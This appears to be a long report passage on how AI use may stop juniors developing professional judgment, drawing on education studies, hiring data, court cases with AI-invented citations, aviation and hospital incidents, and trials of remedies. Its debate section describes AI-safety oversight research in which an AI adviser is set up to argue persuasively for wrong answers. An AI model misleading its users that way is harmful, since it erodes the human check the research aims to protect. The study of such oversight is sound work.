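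Other students kept their judgment or recovered it. They knew the technologies the AI was working with, or realised that they didn't and learned them. They also had the AI work in small steps they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain the code afterwards. Students said that a mid-course lecture and lab on working with AI had helped, as had a looser schedule in the second half. But in the second half they were mostly reworking code from the first, so they also knew it better, and the study can't separate these causes.

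The researchers also gave the students questionnaires with fixed answers, but these did not reveal that students were surrendering their judgment. Only the students' descriptions of their experience in their own words did. An employer who monitors juniors with a rating scale could easily miss the same problem.

AI also makes it harder for mentors to see what a junior understands. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software under volunteer mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues interviewed 15 of the programme's mentors and administrators and read three years of their mailing list. Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding from their code. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked sound and later found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they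 had made a change and got an AI-generated reply. Mentors spent more time checking and less time teaching, and one organisation left the programme because the work was more than it could handle.

Having AI write a junior's work affects the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. When a partner marks up a memo the junior wrote, the comments address the junior's reasoning. If an AI system wrote it, the partner is correcting the AI, and the junior may learn little. Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, so they have only the mentors' view of what newcomers learned. Some mentors also thought AI helped newcomers get started and ask better questions.

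Working developers are more positive. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, about 37% described work that had been out of reach or impractical, and some described learning new skills. The question favoured positive answers, and fewer than one in ten of the developers contacted replied. People may also struggle to check work they couldn't have done alone. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that some developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge, but the survey didn't test whether any had.

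### Junior lawyers and their supervisors

For law, the evidence comes mostly from surveys, several of them by companies that sell to lawyers. For *The mentorship gap*, LexisNexis surveyed 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland in December 2025 and January 2026. It found that 72% were concerned that juniors using AI would struggle to develop legal reasoning and argumentation, and 69% worried that new lawyers lacked skill in verification and checking sources.

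LexisNexis also reports that 2% of lawyers said AI *mainly* strengthens learning. Earlier in the same report, it omits "mainly" and says that only 2% believe AI strengthens their learning. These are different claims, because a lawyer who thinks AI helps juniors in some ways and harms them in others wouldn't be counted in the 2%. LexisNexis sells a legal AI product and recommends that juniors treat AI as a "thinking partner".

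The lawyers it quotes disagree. Bhavisa Patel of Eversheds Sutherland says new lawyers won't have the experience to know when an output is wrong or incomplete. Alessandro Galtieri of Colt Technology Services expects drafting with AI to have little effect on juniors' development, because such work is often just drudgery. Both could be right if a junior learns a great deal from the first fifty contracts and very little from the next two hundred. A firm would then need to keep only a fraction of the old work for juniors, but these surveys don't show what fraction.

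The supervisors have gaps of their own. In a survey described in Law360's *AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds* (2026), 74% of respondents at law firms named partners as the group least prepared to use AI effectively, while 54% named associates and analysts as the most prepared. Partners have a professional duty to supervise juniors, but many of them may know the law better than the tool, while their juniors know the tool better than the law. (Being good at using AI isn't the same as being good at catching its errors, so the associates' lead may not count for much here.)

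Employers' expectations of new lawyers also seem modest. ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows* reports that 76% of attorneys in a Bloomberg Law survey expect graduates to be able to check the citations in AI-generated material. Checking citations would catch a court decision the AI made up, but wouldn't reveal that it had left out a relevant one.

### What worry is worth as evidence

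Many clinicians worry about losing skills, or "deskilling". In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of American doctors and 70% of nurses said it concerned them. Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer, so the difference between the two professions could easily be due to chance. The share of doctors using AI at work at least weekly had risen from 38% to 74% in a year. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) reports that deskilling was also a top concern in an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 clinicians.

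These figures show that the fear of losing skill is common among people who use AI at work, which is a good reason to measure skill, but they don't show that anyone has lost it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 68% of patients shared the concern, but patients can't observe whether their doctor's reasoning has declined. The question also asked about losing skills (deskilling) rather than never developing them (never-skilling).

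A lack of worry wouldn't be reassuring either, because people who have always worked with AI don't know how well they would have done without it. A specific report, such as the mentor's discovery that a successful applicant couldn't use Git, is more informative than a percentage because somebody saw the problem directly. But it doesn't show how common the problem is, or whether the same programme admitted such applicants before AI.

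### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Juniors can learn from work only if somebody hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left.

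Employment of young workers declined in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. If AI can supply codified knowledge, employers have less reason to hire someone who has only that. But people acquire tacit knowledge largely through junior jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But it grew from 15% to 19% in about a year, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research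 suggesting that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. That may be true, but the gap remains after controlling for remote work. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

The Canadian evidence is weaker and more mixed. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that Canadian businesses have been hiring less regardless of AI exposure, which points to a broader slowdown.

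Yet the Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding jobs, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about the same. This resembles the American pattern of less hiring without more departures. The Logic reports a gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers of 13.9 percentage points in 2025, compared with 2.2 in 2015–2019. But the Bank studied unemployed workers of all ages, and its comparison starts well before ChatGPT, so its finding doesn't directly contradict Statistics Canada's.

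### Too few experts, or experts in name only

The supply of skilled reviewers can fall either because a profession hires fewer juniors or because a smaller share of those it hires learn the work. Suppose a profession used to hire 100 juniors a year and 60 of them became good reviewers. If it now hires 80 and trains them as well as before, it will get 48. If it still hires 100 but only 48% learn the work, it will also get 48.

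In the first case, the profession is short of experts and will probably notice, because senior posts will be hard to fill. In the second, it has 52 other people with the same titles and years of service, up from 40, and some of them will be reviewing AI output. Payroll records would show only the first problem. Paying employers to take on juniors would help with that problem but might make the second worse if the new recruits spent their time passing along AI output.

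Medicine seems more exposed to the second problem, since doctors must spend years in supervised training posts before they can practise independently. Software may have both problems. The South Korean founder who let the juniors go told Yu and Moon that people like him can judge AI output because they have long experience. He said the next generation won't be able to, so his own generation is fine. Letting juniors go is rational for a single company, at least for a while. A company that trains a junior bears the cost now and may lose the trained engineer to a competitor, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

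## Case reports from courts, cockpits and clinics

When a professional lets a serious error through, a judge or an accident investigator sometimes works out who looked at what and when, which surveys and payroll records don't show. Most of the recent cases involving AI come from the courts, because lawyers file their work publicly and their opponents have a reason to check it.

### A pupil barrister and five imaginary cases

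In 2024 a homeless man challenged a London council for failing to house him while it reviewed his application. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was a pupil, meaning she was still training for independent practice. In her written argument, she cited five court decisions that did not exist. She also claimed that the Housing Act requires councils to provide accommodation during such a review, when the Act says only that they "may".

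Forey started her pupillage in September 2023, according to the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp and Johnson, 2025). She said she had received little formal supervision in the first six months and none in the next six, when nobody checked her written work. Her chambers disputed this, and the court left the question to the regulator. The law centre that hired her, an overstretched charity, did not check barristers' citations either. The council's solicitor discovered the problem by trying to find the cases she had cited.

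Forey then drafted a reply that called the citation problems "cosmetic errors". She told the law centre's paralegal that she was still learning and, as juniors are supposed to do, asked for the draft to be reviewed, either by the paralegal or by the supervising solicitor. The solicitor asked only that "me" and "I" be changed to "we" before it went out.

Nobody has established where the five cases came from. Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp and Johnson thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They decided against contempt proceedings partly because she was "an extremely junior lawyer" who was apparently working beyond her competence, and because of the questions about her supervisors. They referred both Forey and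 the solicitor to their regulators, and found the paralegal blameless. Forey's inexperience counted in her favour, but the court did not find that it had caused the error.

Forey later identified a real decision that she said she had meant to cite, but acknowledged that it concerned a different part of the Act. If she had cited it instead of the fake case, readers could have found it, but her argument would still have lacked support.

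The same judgment covers an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, in which a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done partly with AI. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application. According to the solicitor's side, a barrister had read the papers and advised against the application, which failed, but had not pointed out the fakes. The exact advice is in dispute. If that account is right, the barrister judged the application correctly but may not have noticed that many of the cases it cited were invented.

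### A partner who chaired the AI subcommittee

Lawyers with far more experience have made similar mistakes. In January 2026 Richard Rollo, a partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief containing fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the AI search tool he used. He had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

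The other side pointed out the errors, and the next day Rollo filed a corrected brief. According to *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the new brief removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the passages. For example, it still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. The decision is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. Rollo's side insisted that its authorities were real and supported its arguments.

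Will ordered the attorney to explain, among other things, whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. In November the court fined him for lack of care but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

This is hard to blame on never-skilling. A partner who read the 2002 decision would probably have seen that it was about something else. The partner presumably also knew that AI invents things, but the physicians in Qazi's trial knew that too, and it had not protected them.

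Adding more lawyers does not reliably prevent AI errors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) listed six lawyers of record for a company whose filings contained defective AI-generated citations. Judges have also admonished lawyers for failing to spot or report fake citations in the other side's filings, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026).

### What Charlotin's database counts

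Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin does not think that is many, all things considered.

In October the legal data company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. People representing themselves usually have no legal training, so we can learn little from their mistakes about how AI affects the training of lawyers.

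The database does not record the lawyers' years of experience. The closest thing to a breakdown is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, which covers the firms in 114 American cases decided by October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. That fits the idea that people without colleagues to check their work let more errors through. But Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American profession, so they would supply many of the cases even if they were no more careless than large firms. Firm size also doesn't show how experienced a lawyer is, since someone practising alone may have done so for forty years.

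Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better AI. If he is right, the decline isn't evidence that lawyers have become better at checking, because the count could fall even if they checked less, as long as the AI invented fewer cases.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. We also can't turn its count into a rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed something sound, or filed something false that no one noticed.

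### Errors that seldom reach a judge

Fabricated citations are a poor test of judgment because anyone can look them up. Sharp and Johnson pointed out that Forey could have searched the National Archives' website. A missed fake shows that nobody checked the citation, and an excellent lawyer in a hurry can make that mistake as easily as a bad one.

A real decision cited for the wrong point is harder to catch. It will pass a search in a citation-checking service and perhaps a quick skim, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains. Someone has to read the decision and understand what the court decided. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that had been set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points the client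 didn't need to concede. Hicks thinks only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch a bad concession. Catching one requires something much closer to the judgment that a never-skilled reviewer might lack.

Courts do sometimes record that an authority was misused. Sharp and Johnson mention a British taxpayer who used AI to prepare an argument for a tax tribunal. The cases he cited were real, but the tribunal found that they did not support his points. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight places in one motion where two lawyers had misquoted an authority, cited one from an irrelevant jurisdiction or cited one for something it did not establish. In both cases, the errors came to light because the court or tribunal read the sources.

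Other errors almost never appear in the record. An opponent will expose a misused decision but has no reason to complain about a needless concession, because it helps them. If a lawyer adopts an AI system's defensible but wrong reading of a contract, the judge rejects it and the file shows an ordinary lost argument. Much legal advice never reaches a court. In the example of the broken machine, the factory's owner might read the confident memo, give up a good claim for lost profit, and never learn that other courts had disagreed.

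The tax tribunal suggested asking an AI tool to list the weaknesses of the argument it was helping to make. Sharp and Johnson doubted that this would reduce the risks much, and called checking the output against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard". They are clearly right about fake citations, but the memo about lost profit would pass that check. Asking the tool for the best argument on the other side might help more in that case, provided someone then read the decisions the tool returned.

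### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the speed readings then disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, leaving two copilots at the controls.

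The pilots therefore had to fly by hand at cruising altitude, with unreliable speed readings and without the aircraft's usual protection against stalling. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.) The copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never recognised the stall or tried to recover from it, and the aircraft hit the water less than three minutes after the captain's return.

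BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) lists 2,936 flying hours for the copilot who was flying, 6,547 for the other copilot and 10,988 for the captain. If general inexperience explained the crew's failure to recognise the stall, one of the two more experienced pilots should have recognised it. The captain had less chance to, since he had missed the beginning and had to work out what was happening from confusing instruments.

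A narrower gap in the copilots' training explains more. Neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The autopilot normally did the flying at that height, so they had little chance to learn on the job. This resembles never-skilling in one narrow task, in otherwise fully trained people. A senior pilot could have the same gap, and total flying hours would not show it.

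But the BEA attributed the crash to more than training. It found that crews in earlier incidents had also repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure, and those flights did not crash. It also listed the copilots' surprise, the lack of a clear display showing that the speeds disagreed, and the behaviour of the stall warning. The warning cut out when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept as valid. It could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm.

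Another factor the BEA identified resembles bad AI advice. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, kept reappearing during the emergency, and the BEA thought its indications might have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. A pilot would have had to recognise the stall independently to know to ignore the display. Casner's simulator tests found a similar weakness in airline pilots.

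### Thirty-eight tablets

Equally detailed accounts from medicine are harder to find, and one of the best predates generative AI. In 2013 a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the incident in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

A junior doctor training in paediatrics meant to order 160 milligrams of a drug for a boy who weighed 38.6 kilograms. The ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied the dose by his weight. The doctor and the pharmacist who checked the order both dismissed the software's overdose alert. They were used to seeing many alerts that did not matter. A robot then packed the tablets. A nurse covering an unfamiliar ward thought the number of tablets was strange, but scanned the barcode and saw that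 they matched the order. The boy took them and had a seizure, but survived.

Wachter mostly blamed the system's design and how people had come to trust it. Lack of skill explains little here, since the pharmacist was not a trainee and almost anyone would find 38 tablets odd. The nurse did find it odd, but she took the barcode as confirmation that the order was right, when it could confirm only that the tablets matched the order. In Marcoccia's experiments, too, a machine's answer removed doubts that people should have kept.

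### Whether an expert would have done better

In several of these cases, people relied on a check that someone or something else had not really made. The law centre trusted its barrister, the Delaware partner trusted a junior attorney and a paralegal, and the nurse trusted a barcode. An experiment in which one person reviews one AI answer would not show this. Case reports are useful for finding such mechanisms, which researchers can then test.

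Case reports are much worse at isolating the effect of skill. The High Court could not test whether a barrister with twenty years' experience would have done the same as Forey under the same pressure. The Delaware partner is in the record because he failed, so he is not a fair comparison. An experienced lawyer who noticed a fake citation and deleted it before filing would not appear there.

For the same reason, even a database that recorded seniority could mislead. Suppose it listed 60 failures by junior lawyers and 40 by senior ones. If juniors had prepared 8,000 filings and seniors 2,000, the failure rate would be 0.75% for juniors and 2% for seniors. The seniors might have been more careless or taken harder cases.

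## Trials of ways to help or train weaker reviewers

Requiring someone to open and read every cited decision would have prevented many of the court errors, but weak judgment has no remedy that simple. Employers can try to compensate for it by having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output, warning them about errors, or giving them a second AI that argues with the first. They can also try to build reviewers' judgment through practice. Researchers have tested ways to compensate for weak judgment much more than ways to build it, probably because those trials take an afternoon rather than months.

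### Answering before the AI does

In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, a 2026 article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus advises, "Do the work first, consult AI second." People who already have an answer can compare it with the AI's. Trattner cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which answering first reduced overreliance on AI. The doctors in Xu's skin experiment showed a weak effect in the same direction.

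But an AI can still talk many people out of a right answer they recorded first. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They recorded an answer and a confidence rating, then discussed the claim with an AI. In 140 sessions, a person who had started with the right answer faced a single AI adviser arguing for the wrong one. People kept the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much doing so helped. The adviser also had three rounds to argue its case, which is more than an AI usually gets.

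A more basic problem is that the usefulness of a first answer depends on the reviewer's skill. Suppose an AI system errs in 20 of 200 yes-or-no cases. An expert who is right 90% of the time when working alone, including on the cases the AI gets wrong, will disagree with 18 of the 20 wrong outputs and 18 of the 180 correct ones, so half of the expert's disagreements will be with wrong outputs. A novice who is right half the time will disagree with 10 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the correct ones. Only a tenth of the novice's disagreements will be with wrong outputs, the same share the novice would find by picking cases at random.

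Recording first answers still helps the employer. A supervisor who reads a few dozen of them can see what a junior would have decided alone, which the finished reports don't show.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are easy to give, and Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants pretended to be doctors looking for an invented disease. Each picture of a tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A fictitious AI labelled 60 samples and got every sample of one type wrong, 10 in all. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

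The first experiment had 175 university students, the second had 198 people recruited online, and the third had 243. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with AI | Errors after AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
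| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but never had AI help | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments look encouraging, but the first provides only weak evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". The only reliable difference between groups in that experiment was between students told "20% wrong" and students told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

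In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still helped after the AI was switched off, because unwarned people then did reliably worse than people who had never had AI help, and warned people did not. But warned and unwarned people did not differ reliably from each other at that stage either.

Most people in the third experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet those with AI help made about eight times as many errors on the affected samples as those without it. People can know how often a system errs without knowing which outputs are wrong, as the physicians in Qazi's trial also found despite 20 hours of training.

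These participants could have caught nearly every error by looking at the picture. The experiments therefore test whether a warning gets people to use a skill they already have. Someone without the skill who is told that 20% of outputs are wrong can only reject outputs more or less at random. Rejecting 20 of 100 outputs that way would, on average, stop four errors and throw out 16 correct answers.

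After the AI was switched off, the participants also saw some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI leaned more towards its mistaken pattern on these samples than people who had not. In the first two experiments, warnings did not reliably change this tendency. This is a small laboratory version of mis-skilling, in which an error learned on clear cases spreads to ambiguous ones.

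### A second AI that argues with the first

In AI safety research, "debate" means that two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent tries to expose it. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

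*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier trials of debate, which had produced mixed results by 2024. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That sounds promising for weak reviewers, who are usually worse at this than the debaters.

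The COVID-19 experiment gave the debaters sources to cite. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy barely changed with a single adviser, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of debate's advantage came from leading fewer people to abandon correct answers. Among people who were unsure of a correct answer, 11.8% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 40.7% after talking to a single adviser. Debate was not reliably better than a single adviser at correcting initially wrong answers.

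Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where zero is perfect. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which people talked to a single adviser. Someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score.

The comparison gives debate an advantage, though, because the single adviser was designed to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. People ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and about 37% when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have done at least as well as they did with debate. Debate can therefore help most when the AI is often wrong or nobody knows how often it is wrong,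 which may well be true in ambiguous cases.

Carro and colleagues had stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, argue over questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). In five experiments, people made 507 judgments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it.

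That is a real gain, but each question had two possible answers, so the judges finished only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote combining several people's judgments did better, at 65.3%.

The researchers also tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. They describe the benefit as transferring to related questions, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, debate helps people judge the question being debated but may teach them little that they can apply to other questions.

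AI judges did much better. On the same set of topics, GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before reading any debate and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at about 85% but fell to 79%, though that drop may have been chance. The comparison with people isn't fair, because the models may have read about these topics in training. Still, an employer who cared only about accuracy might reasonably question the need for a human judge. Replacing the human with another model would remove the independent check the human was supposed to provide.

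A human judge may not provide that check either. Suppose one AI recommends restarting the blood thinner for the 80-year-old and another argues against it. The second would probably mention that the bleed was near the brain's surface and that the MRI showed iron staining. This would usefully fix the omission, but the junior doctor would still have to decide how much those findings count against a high stroke score. A doctor who can't do that has to go with whichever AI is more convincing. And if both debaters are copies of one model, as in these two experiments, a fact the model lacks will probably not come up.

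Debate would help the junior lawyer in the contract example. A second AI would present the other line of court decisions, and the lawyer could then see that the question is open, which is what the client needs to hear. But the judges in these experiments had to choose a side. An employer using debate on ambiguous cases would have to let reviewers answer that neither side had settled the matter.

The AI that wrote an answer can also help people check it. In one study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people used the internet to verify GPT-4's answers, some with guidance from GPT-4 itself. Such guidance may save a novice a lot of time, but it means the system under review determines what gets checked.

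### Practice with an assistant that errs

In Verification Learning Theory, Trattner tries to work out what kind of practice would help people learn to judge claims. The theory covers practice in which a learner judges a claim with an assistant's help and then reads a correct explanation from another source. For example, an assistant might say there isn't enough evidence that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, because the only trial was on trained athletes. Checking who took part in the trial gives the learner practice with a rule that works on other topics, whereas copying the verdict only teaches them something about the drink.

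Learners check less as an assistant seems more reliable, so occasional errors could help keep them checking. In the earlier example, the assistant was said to be right 80% of the time. Four wrong verdicts among the 20 would have kept the learner's estimate of its accuracy at 80% instead of letting it rise.

Trattner simulated learners who practised with or without such errors, or with questions that can't be answered by copying the verdict. These simulated learners worked through 24 claims over three weekly sessions and took a test without AI 90 days later.

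| Practice | Share of claims checked | Gain on the later test, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right, learner gives a verdict | 16% | – |
| Assistant said to err but never does | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Assistant errs as often as stated | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Assistant always right, but the question can't be answered by copying | 100% | 5.8 points |

No people took part, so the numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence for it. Still, based on these numbers, trainers may not need an assistant that makes mistakes. If a better question works as well or better, it also avoids Bainbridge's worry that people will stop trusting a machine made less reliable on purpose.

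The gains are modest, which makes the theory hard to test. One of its main predictions is that warning people about errors adds nothing once the question requires them to check. Trattner calculates that ruling out an effect larger than two points would take about 530 people in each group.

A trainer also has to distinguish learning from caution, because people who have seen an assistant fail may accept fewer claims of every kind. A trainer who measured only the catch rate would mistake this caution for learning. In another of Trattner's simulations, added caution with no learning lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on claims that deserved acceptance and raised it by 4.3 points on those that deserved rejection or an undecided verdict.

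A small trial with real trainees had similar elements. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* assigned 45 first-year residents at a Chinese hospital to study for an hour a day with textbooks and medical websites, with ChatGPT alone, or with ChatGPT plus a weekly session in which a senior doctor reviewed and corrected its answers. The residents with the weekly session did best. The session replaced an hour of self-study, so extra time doesn't explain the result. But only they had a weekly hour with a senior doctor, and that may have helped more than the practice in correcting AI.

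### Seeded errors and simulation

Airports have the longest experience with planting fake threats for reviewers to find. For more than two decades, software has inserted images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. After a screener flags or misses one, a message explains that the threat was not real. The airport records how often each screener catches the fake threats, and screeners practice finding items that almost never turn up.

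The immediate message partly answers Bainbridge's objection, because it lets people separate planted errors from real ones. A hospital could also plant errors in AI advice. Missing a fake gun harms nobody, but a planted drug dose that a doctor accepts could reach a patient, so the software would have to block it every time. Reviewers might also get good at spotting the kinds of error that the hospital usually plants. Finally, people can disagree about whether a recommendation weighs the evidence badly, which is less clear-cut than whether an object is a gun.

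*Flight rules for clinical AI* gives Britain's diabetic eye screening programme as one of the few examples in medicine where the people who grade images have their accuracy tested regularly. It suggests that hospitals also track how often clinicians agree with their AI. But a doctor who agrees 98% of the time may have an excellent AI or may have stopped checking its output, and planting errors in that output can show which.

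Simulation avoids the danger to patients, but people who know they are in an exercise may be more alert than usual. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes both scenarios in which the AI fails and unannounced breaks from AI during ordinary work.

*From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) applies these ideas to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. After a simulated consultation, a student would correct a draft with planted errors, starting with one obvious type and moving on to subtler ones. In a later exercise, every fact in the draft would be correct but the emphasis would be wrong, and the student would rewrite it and explain why. This is closer to an ambiguous case than correcting a false blood pressure reading. Students would also rate how thoroughly they had checked, then see how many errors they had caught.

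Raka and colleagues write that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI-drafted notes. Some teachers have already started training students to check AI output. AAMC reports that medical students at the University of Missouri may have to sort it into accurate and invented parts.

### In what order should people learn?

Ke and colleagues, who wrote about the routes to never-skilling, also proposed an order for training. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) adapts it for dentists. Students would first learn to read X-rays, make diagnoses and plan treatment without AI doing the reasoning, and would take exams without AI. Next, they would look for errors in AI-written reports, compare their own work with and without AI, and explain why they accepted or overrode a recommendation. They would use AI with patients only after these stages, under supervision, and would still take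 some tests without it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Psychiatric Training* recommends much the same for psychiatrists, and adds that trainees should move on when they have shown they are ready, whatever year they are in. This seems sensible, because time served is a poor guide to skill, but it requires a way to judge readiness. Raka and colleagues also want students to write their own notes before they edit an AI's, but they say nobody has established when students should make that switch.

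These are proposals, and no trial seems to have tested a whole sequence. The learning experiments only partly support them. Assistants that gave answers often left people knowing less, but the tutor that gave hints and the children's code generator did no detectable harm. These results support restricting AI that does beginners' reasoning for them, but they don't show that every beginner should wait before using AI at all. Quinn would allow it as a study aid from the beginning.

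Hospitals also have a reason to let residents use AI scribes before they learn to write notes themselves. In an evaluation that Raka and colleagues cite, the scribes saved residents 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with 13 minutes for the average user. Few overworked residents will want to give up that time to practise writing notes.

Abdulnour and colleagues proposed a method called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching) for everyday supervision when a junior has already asked the AI. With the 80-year-old, a supervisor might first ask what the junior thought was wrong, what they had asked the AI and whether its answer had changed their mind. The supervisor would then ask what evidence counted for and against restarting the blood thinner, and why the junior trusted this system on this question. Next, the junior would say what they had missed, and the supervisor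 would add to it. Finally, they would agree on what the junior should learn about both brain bleeds and the AI.

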